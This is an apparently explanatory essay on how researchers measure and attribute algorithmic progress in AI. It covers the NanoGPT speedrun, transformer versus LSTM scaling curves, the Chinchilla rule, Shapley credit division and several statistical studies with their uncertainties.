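Still, 1.1 looks low. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that the contestants use, cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, which is nearly a factor of 1.1 by itself. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 9 of 28 seconds saved during 2025 to engineering. The 1.1 figure and these gains can both be right if some new methods reduced the number of operations but made each one slower.

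Dollar costs have fallen much further. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), said that training the full-sized GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that matching it on 22 tests cost $73 in 2026, a 600-fold reduction. "Measuring the dark energy of AI progress" estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. If so, better methods, data and software, along with any fall in prices after 2024, account for the remaining factor of roughly 60.

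### The limits of the race

The race favors methods that help early in training. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes trying several newer optimizers, all of which lost. They build up information slowly and need more than about 1,500 steps to become useful, while the record run at the time lasted 1,440. They might still win in a longer run.

djdumpling's team set its record with a small correction to attention. The correction lowered the loss enough to allow 30 fewer steps, which would have saved 1.6 seconds on their test machine. Its extra arithmetic cancelled about two-thirds of that, leaving a gain of under 0.6 seconds.

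With margins this small, random variation can look like improvement. When METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve on a record from March 2026, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting. Newer models made real but modest improvements.

Some of the contestants' methods work at larger scale. Jordan's team applied the version of October 18, 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as large. The model matched the full-sized GPT-2 on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings and cost $233 to train. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the records from that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the baseline, so most of the gain carried over. Developers have also used Muon to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan accepts that some other tricks, including the limits on extreme outputs,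 probably will not scale.

The latest record is harder to interpret. In July 2026, METR described progress in the race as fairly regular and estimated that each further 1% improvement took around 16 hours of human work. Three months later, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the time by 83% in one step.

The earlier record runs left the machines' ordinary processors mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only a few times in the collection, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is 0.03 to 0.19, but most of the overall gain comes from ordinary phrases.

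Including this step, training is about 400 times faster than the baseline. But building the table is mostly counting and sorting, so most of this work would not appear in a total of floating-point operations. The system also uses far more text than the 0.73 billion tokens used for the early 2025 record. A network that relies on a lookup table can have the same loss as the 2024 baseline but differ in its other abilities.

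## Attention and gains that grow with scale

The compute needed to reach a given quality fell faster for translation than for image recognition, largely because of a new network design, the transformer. Later experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage over older networks is modest at small compute budgets and very large at big ones, so it may be impossible to state its gain as a single number.

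### How neural networks overtook phrase-based translation

A phrase-based system, the standard method before 2016, splits a sentence into short phrases, looks up possible translations of each in a large table, and searches for the combination and order with the best score. The table and the weights in the score come from translated texts, but people designed the steps and chose what the score measures.

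Researchers compared translation systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human translation. On a widely used English-to-French test from 2014, a standard phrase-based baseline scored 33.3 and the best phrase-based system scored 37.0. That year Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google scored 34.8 with a combination of five neural networks. A related team beat the phrase-based record in 2015 with 37.5, and in 2016 a single network from Google, GNMT, scored 39.9.

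Hernandez and Brown put the training compute of the 2014 system at 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP and that of GNMT at 1.4 × 10^20, an increase of only 3.5-fold. GNMT was also deeper and added residual connections and attention. Without a scaling curve for the 2014 design, there is no way to tell how much of the five-point improvement the extra compute would have produced by itself.

### LSTMs and attention

Both systems were built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. At step t it uses the current token and its own previous output to compute some candidate values, z, and three "gates", f, i and o, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. It then updates its state c and its output h:

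c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × z

h_t = o × tanh(c_t)

The gate f sets how much of the old state is kept, i sets how much new information enters, and o sets how much of the state appears in the output. If f stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored value remains after 100 tokens, but almost nothing remains if f stays at 0.9. The error signal is multiplied by the same values of f as it passes back along the state, so values close to 1 keep it from vanishing over long stretches of text.

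In the 2014 system, one LSTM processed the English sentence and another produced the French one. The second network received only the first's final state, so a 50-word sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a five-word one. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this limit the same year with attention. Their program keeps the first network's output for every English word. Before producing each French word, it gives every English word a relevance score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the stored outputs. The conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

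### The transformer

In 2017, another team at Google removed the recurrence and used attention to relate the tokens of a text to one another. For each token, a transformer layer multiplies the token's numbers by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The relevance of token j to token i is

score = (query of i · key of j) / √d

where d is the length of the query. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists.

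Several such calculations, called heads, run in parallel with different matrices. A small network with two layers of weights then processes each token's result separately. The transformer adds residual connections and normalization around both parts, using the inventions that had made deep image networks trainable. Attention does not account for word order, so the model also needs information about each token's position. In a language model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

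An LSTM cannot start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. A transformer in training has the whole text available, so it can compute every query, key, value and score in a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but is constant in a self-attention layer. But the number of scores grows with the square of the length, from a million for 1,000 tokens to four million for 2,000.

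Parallel processing shortens training, which lets developers use much more compute within a few weeks or months. It does not itself reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't shift the curve of performance against FLOP. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to compute all the steps of an LSTM-like network together, by guessing every state and correcting the guesses in a few rounds. This ran up to 665 times faster than simple step-by-step processing. Developers in 2017 had no such method for LSTMs, so they would have left much of any additional hardware idle.

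### Savings measured on translation

Hernandez and Brown estimated how much compute the transformer saved at two fixed levels of English-to-French translation. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and matched the 2014 system about 20% of the way through. The saving is therefore

4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and reached GNMT's level after about 68% of that training, using a ninth of GNMT's compute. These figures imply that the required compute halved every six months over three years and every four months over one year, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months.

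The transformer's gain could still grow with scale even though the harder target shows the smaller saving, because the two comparisons start from different models. GNMT, the starting point for the harder target, already had attention and residual connections, so there was less left to gain.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20- to 50-fold from the same published runs. For the upper end, they compare the larger transformer with a system that needed 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for similar results. That system combined several convolutional networks, so part of the ratio comes from the extra compute used to train several networks for a small gain in accuracy.

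### Small gains at small scale

Published translation systems differed in many ways at once. In work first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments to separate the effects of the changes that improved language models. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

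| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of a layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original fixed encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a gated non-linearity | GeLU, a smoothed ReLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |

The separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early transformer, multiply to 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, the gain was only 7.9. An old component can perform badly in a network designed around its replacement, which makes the replacement look more valuable than it was. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

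They include rough estimates from other studies for three things they did not test: twofold for mixture of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains they did test gives a total of about 76-fold. An earlier statistical study by Ho and colleagues estimated the total between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, about 290 times as much.

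### A curve with a different slope

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on C4, a collection of web text, to see whether scale could explain the gap. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The researchers fitted a power law to the best results of each design, assuming a loss floor of 1.9.

| Design | Exponent a | Coefficient A |
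|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have almost the same slope, so the refinements between them shifted the curve almost in parallel. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at the compute budgets typical of 2017.

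They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 budgets | Share, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

This leaves only a 6.5-fold gap to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be as low as 20-fold.

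Articles about earlier versions of the paper give other figures. Epoch AI quotes gains of 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP, 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 and more than 20,000-fold at 10^23, and Forethought quotes 91-fold for 2017. The small-scale figures are close to those in the current version. The total gain over the full range differs about sixfold, partly because the current version stops at a smaller compute budget and partly because small changes in slope have a large effect over such a wide range.

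### Rebalancing model size and data

The second source of gain in the table was a change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. The 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, developers would use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally, roughly threefold each. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained with it. Later studies traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small test models, a parameter count that left out the table of token representations, and a fixed warm-up period.

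DeepMind fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the loss due to a model that is too small, and the third is the loss due to too little data. Enlarging the model cannot reduce the third term. With 10^22 FLOP, the two rules give the following results:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
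|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.23 |
| Chinchilla | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.14 |

The Chinchilla rule reaches the Kaplan rule's loss with 3.4 times less compute. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, its gain is about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, and about 18 at 10^24. The gain shrinks and then grows because the two rules recommend different splits at smaller and larger scales but nearly the same one at around 10^19 FLOP, where an experiment could not have shown which rule was better.

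The 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets is what developers would have saved if they had all switched from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers used. The Kaplan rule was not published until 2020, so the developers of the first transformers can't have followed it.

### Progress depends on the reference

Gundlach and colleagues follow a transformer whose design stays the same while its compute grows about fourfold each year. Its advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all. Its advantage over a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule also grows, but at a different rate than against the LSTM. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the reference model is named.

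Much of the growth in the transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes from expressing a difference in loss as a multiple of compute. According to the fitted lines, a modern transformer's loss is about 0.56 lower than an LSTM's at 10^16 FLOP, 0.64 lower at 10^19 and 0.56 lower at 10^22. The gap hardly changes, but the LSTM's curve is flattening, so closing it takes an ever larger multiple of the LSTM's compute. If the two fitted lines had been parallel, the gap would have narrowed steadily.

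### How firm is the difference in slope?

The extrapolation extends far beyond the LSTM data. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The LSTM's fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, so even the 29-fold gain lies somewhat outside the data. An LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, over 100 million times its largest run, to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

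Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents. If that difference were 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Holding the coefficient A fixed instead would widen the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, but this is a less sensible test because it also changes the losses within the range they measured. In both cases, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the total.

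More tuning might have improved the LSTM, and the way it was built and trained may also have made it a weak baseline. It had a single recurrent layer, and Gundlach and colleagues enlarged the model only by widening that layer. The vocabulary table, with 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, held about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. The largest transformer had 16 layers and more than half of its parameters outside the table. The LSTM's error signal also reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could relate all 128 tokens of a passage. However, a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size they tried, and such short passages may understate the transformer's advantage on long texts.

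Earlier studies disagree about whether slopes differ between designs. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, by Joel Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2022), that found little change in exponents. But Bansal's team studied how translation improves with more data, and two designs can gain equally from data while gaining different amounts from compute. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol (2021) found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech, as Gundlach and colleagues did in text.

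Sanderson and colleagues proposed a distinction between "compute-dependent" inventions, whose benefits appear mainly at scale, and "compute-independent" ones, and classed the transformer as compute-dependent. They tested several other inventions on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps.

| Invention | Proposed class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
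|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some pairs of tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, in which heads share keys and values | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The dependent inventions improved with size, as predicted, but the supposedly independent ones lost part of their advantage. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both dependent inventions ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

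### Recurrent networks at larger scale

Newer recurrent networks provide a better test of whether recurrence itself causes a flat curve. Many of them use a linear update, in which the new state is a multiple of the old one plus a term from the current token. Two such steps combine into one of the same form:

b × (a × state + x) + y = (b × a) × state + (b × x + y)

A computer can therefore combine neighboring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in ten rounds.

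*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern relative of the LSTM with a standard transformer in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every compute budget. The best xLSTM for a given budget was also larger than the best transformer. On the 8,192-token passages in the main experiments, recurrence took less arithmetic than attention, which left more compute for the rest of the network. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, but the result covers far larger budgets than the LSTM experiments did.

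In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid in which three of every four layers are recurrent. They trained each design on the same data with the same settings, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When they gave all three designs the same exponents, the hybrid had a lower coefficient for data, 83.7 compared with 94.9. They project that the hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than the transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion, but the projection is uncertain. At 10^22 FLOP, the expected advantage in loss is 0.04, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

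These networks differ greatly from the LSTMs of 2017. Danieli and colleagues stayed closer to the original by keeping the gates non-linear, although they simplified the connections between them. At 7 billion parameters, their LSTM had a slightly better perplexity than a transformer (9.16 compared with 9.55), but the transformer still did better on some tests of everyday reasoning. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that a plain LSTM would need more than 1,000 times the transformer's compute to match it at that size.

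The rest of the network is probably the explanation. Danieli and colleagues put their LSTM cells in a deep stack taken from a transformer, with its feed-forward layers, and added components from a newer recurrent design. If so, much of the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers came from depth and the surrounding layers, and attention was one of several ways to obtain it. In 2017, however, attention was the one that let developers train such a stack quickly on parallel hardware.

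### Crediting the invention and the compute

Multiplying the 352-fold and 3.7-fold gains gives a gain of about 1,300-fold for an early transformer with the best split of compute, compared with about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. The further 17-fold gain came from using the same design with more compute. The gain would have stayed near 77-fold if budgets had not grown, and developers without the transformer would have spent the same compute on a flatter curve, if they could have trained such large LSTMs at all. Researchers can report the gain at each budget, but they cannot assign the further 17-fold to the invention or the compute alone, because it required both.

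This difficulty arises only if the slopes really differ. If a larger experiment with well-tuned LSTMs found parallel curves, the transformer's gain would be the same at every scale, and researchers could credit it separately from the compute.

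## How credit is divided between compute and algorithms

When two causes reinforce each other, each one's share of the credit depends on which comes first in the calculation. The 17-fold gain is an example, because it required both the transformer and larger compute budgets.

Suppose that an image classifier starts with an accuracy of 40%. Its developers can give it more compute, a better method or both, with these invented results:

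| | Old method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute budget | 40% | 50% |
| Larger compute budget | 60% | 80% |

Together the two changes add 40 percentage points. If the developers add the compute first, it adds 20 points and the method then adds another 20, so each gets half the credit. If they start with the method, it adds 10 points and the compute then adds 30, so the compute gets three-quarters of the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because each credits the second change with 10 points that appear only when developers make both changes. There is no factual basis for crediting those 10 points to either one.

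The Shapley rule averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Compute gets (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points, and the method gets (20 + 10) / 2 = 15. With two causes, this splits the joint 10 points equally; with three, there are six orders to average. It is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable causes get equal shares, but the equal split is still a convention. For a developer deciding whether to buy chips, the average of 25 is the wrong figure, because the chips will add either 20 points or 30, depending on the method already in use.

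### Predicting results that nobody measured

For some older kinds of software, researchers have tested both old and new algorithms on both old and new hardware. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better hardware.

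A full set of such runs would be very expensive for large neural networks, so researchers fit a formula to published systems and use it to predict the missing results.

### Image networks

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu did this for 124 networks with published ImageNet scores. Their formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

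C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / AlexNet's images)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the year term and both logarithm terms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%.

Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C. Doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods therefore take 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months, to improve C as much as doubling compute does. Erdil and Besiroglu's published figure of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, comes from refitting the formula to many random resamples of their data. The year term in D is too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that the new methods mostly saved compute and did little to reduce the number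 of images needed.

They then used the formula and the Shapley rule to divide up the improvement between pairs of well-known networks.

| From | To | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a still larger one | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

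The share credited to better methods falls in later years because developers increased compute and data faster. The formula can't show whether invention slowed, since it assumes that methods add the same 0.159 to C every year. Compute adds as much as methods do when it grows 2.8-fold a year. ResNet-50 came about three years after AlexNet and used about five times as much compute, which is growth of only 1.7-fold a year. Over the ten years from AlexNet to ViT-e, compute would have needed to grow about 30,000-fold to match the contribution of methods, and its larger share implies that it grew by more. AlexNet and ResNet-50 also learned from the same images, while the later networks learned from much larger collections.

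Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few networks to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. Measuring performance in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) instead of percentage points changed the shares in the table by less than three points.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. Their measure was the loss on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They started from the formula behind the Chinchilla rule and replaced the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, with "effective" amounts that grow each year:

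loss = A / (N × e^(g × years))^a + B / (D × e^(h × years))^b

The rates g and h describe how quickly new methods make parameters and text more productive. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

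Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as using 22,000 times the compute would have. The uncertainty grows quickly over so long a period. For ten years of progress, the interval from the preferred version of their estimate runs from about 340-fold to about 100 million-fold. They also point out that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

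One way to divide the credit is to compare growth rates. Physical compute grew about a million-fold while better methods made it about 22,000 times more effective, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. In powers of ten, compute contributed 6 of the 10.3, or 58%, and methods contributed the other 42%.

The second way applies the Shapley rule to the predicted improvement between particular models. It gives compute, meaning more parameters and more text, 60% to 95% of the credit.

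| From | To | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 7% |

The share of credit that goes to methods falls over time here too. Faster growth in spending on compute explains this better than a slowdown in invention. Ho and colleagues checked for a slowdown by allowing the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year. For every year they tried from 2016 to 2020, the later rate was slightly or substantially faster. The test is too weak to establish an acceleration, but it gives no support for a slowdown.

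### When laboratories choose their own compute

All of this assumes that every laboratory in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ, and that they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. His argument uses a simplified formula with only the data term:

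ln(loss) = constant − b × ln D − c × year − b × q

Here q is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is c / b. Researchers can observe D and the year but not q, so they have to leave q out.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their low losses come partly from the data and partly from the methods. A researcher who sees only the data will give it credit for both. The estimate of b will then be too high, leaving less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, and progress in methods will look slower than it was. The error can also go the other way if laboratories with better methods stop at a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat their rivals. Data then looks less useful than it is, and progress in methods looks faster than it was.

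Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. When the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, the estimated rate was 16.5%. When it was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure its actual size.

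A comparison with experiments that keep the method fixed suggests that the real error could be larger. Such experiments have no hidden differences in quality, and a replication of the Chinchilla analysis estimates b at about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04. Dividing by a b that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to their whole result, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

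Such a large correction is hard to believe. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from changes in network design alone, in controlled experiments with tiny models, where the transformer's advantage is smallest. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two values of b could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the range of model sizes in their data. The objection shows that their interval is too narrow, but not by how much, or whether their estimate is too high or too low.

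### Separate terms for each developer

A partial remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) do this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They take each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and convert it to log-odds. They then explain the result by the model's compute, release period and developer, and treat whatever is left over as specific to that model.

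Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation and the developer 14%. Shared progress over time explains little, and nearly half of the variation remains unexplained. Compute matters more for the best models. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
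|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Model-specific remainder | −1.3 |

By this calculation, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. But the figure for GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside guess, because its developer never published one. If the guess is too high, compute gets too much credit and the remainder has to be negative to compensate, as it is in the table. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

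Shared progress between the first and last of the three periods was equivalent to an estimated 7.5-fold increase in compute. The estimate for the middle period is just as large, so all of the measured progress came between the first and middle periods. The 7.5-fold gain is therefore a poor basis for a yearly rate.

The developer terms remove lasting differences between companies, but a company can still give a model a larger budget because its early tests went well. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

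### A common scale of capability

Most tests are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, which limits any study based on a single test. Anson Ho, who had co-led the 2024 language-model study, worked with a different group to combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests with one formula:

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

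Each model has one capability value, and each test has a difficulty and a value s that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models' capabilities can therefore be compared even if the models never took the same test.

The team then assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

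Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, such as Llama 2, that share a training recipe. Differences between laboratories cannot distort that comparison, so it avoids much of Whitfill's problem. Across three Llama families, k averages 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year (e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6).

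The first two Llama families give estimates of fivefold and fourfold improvement a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the team could not explain the difference. Including the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

The team also ran an ordinary regression on compute and release date for all the models together, the kind of analysis that Whitfill criticizes. It gave 20-fold a year, or 4.3 doublings, compared with 2.6 doublings for the sixfold within-family estimate. If the within-family estimate is right, the regression overstates the number of doublings a year by a factor of about 1.7, far less than nine.

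The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would have raised it by about 0.3 with no growth in compute. These figures imply that methods and data account for a little over half of the increase, although the uncertainty in the 0.3 allows anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths. The order in which the two causes are counted makes no difference, because the formula adds them and so assumes that they do not interact.

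This is a much larger share for methods than Mertens and colleagues found. One reason is that they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the Rosetta data, every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded reasoning models, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on compute.

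Kaplan gives methods an even larger role, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Overestimating the compute of recent models shifts credit from methods to compute in all studies of this kind.

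### How wide the estimates range

A 2026 Epoch AI survey of the evidence found estimates for language models with error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Besides the studies above, the survey covers two 2025 studies, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with a later, wider interval | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
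| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, within families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| The same, matching models of similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around his overall guess of 20 |
| The same Rosetta data, ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The rows are not independent, since three use the same data and all rely on published models instead of controlled experiments. The ranges also differ in kind. The last is a guess, which Epoch's author gives as an 80% interval and says might change from day to day. It includes later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, for which developers publish too little to estimate a trend. The author, who worked on the 2024 study, also describes Whitfill's objection to that study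 as potentially devastating.

A simpler comparison supports a rate of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, an older version of the test that Mertens and colleagues used. Epoch estimates that this gap corresponds to a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

A tenfold gain each year is harder to reconcile with the history of inventions. It would amount to about a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models have fairly similar designs, and Epoch's author doubts that the changes between them could account for so much. The essay suggests that better training data and a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale explain most of the difference.

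### What a time trend contains

All of these formulas use time to represent everything that improved performance apart from the compute and data that researchers could count. This includes new designs and optimizers, but also better text, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better ways of using text.

Some of the rest is uncounted compute. When developers distill a small model from a larger one, they usually leave the larger model's training out of the total, so the small model looks more efficient than it is. The Rosetta team excluded models it knew were distilled, but developers often don't say whether they used distillation. Including the known distilled models changed the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

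Faster code can also be mistaken for a better method. When a paper gives only the hardware and the training time, Erdil and Besiroglu often assume that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. If the developer's code reached 45%, the run used 1.5 times as many operations as they estimated, and their formula counts the difference as algorithmic progress.

Developers may also prepare their models for particular tests. To check this, the Rosetta team estimated capabilities once from tests that leading laboratories had reported and once from tests they had not. Models did better on the reported tests by 0.12 units, about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

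A constant trend can miss sudden changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss fell seven times faster starting in February 2026, which a trend fitted to OpenAI's models from 2022 through 2025 would not have predicted.

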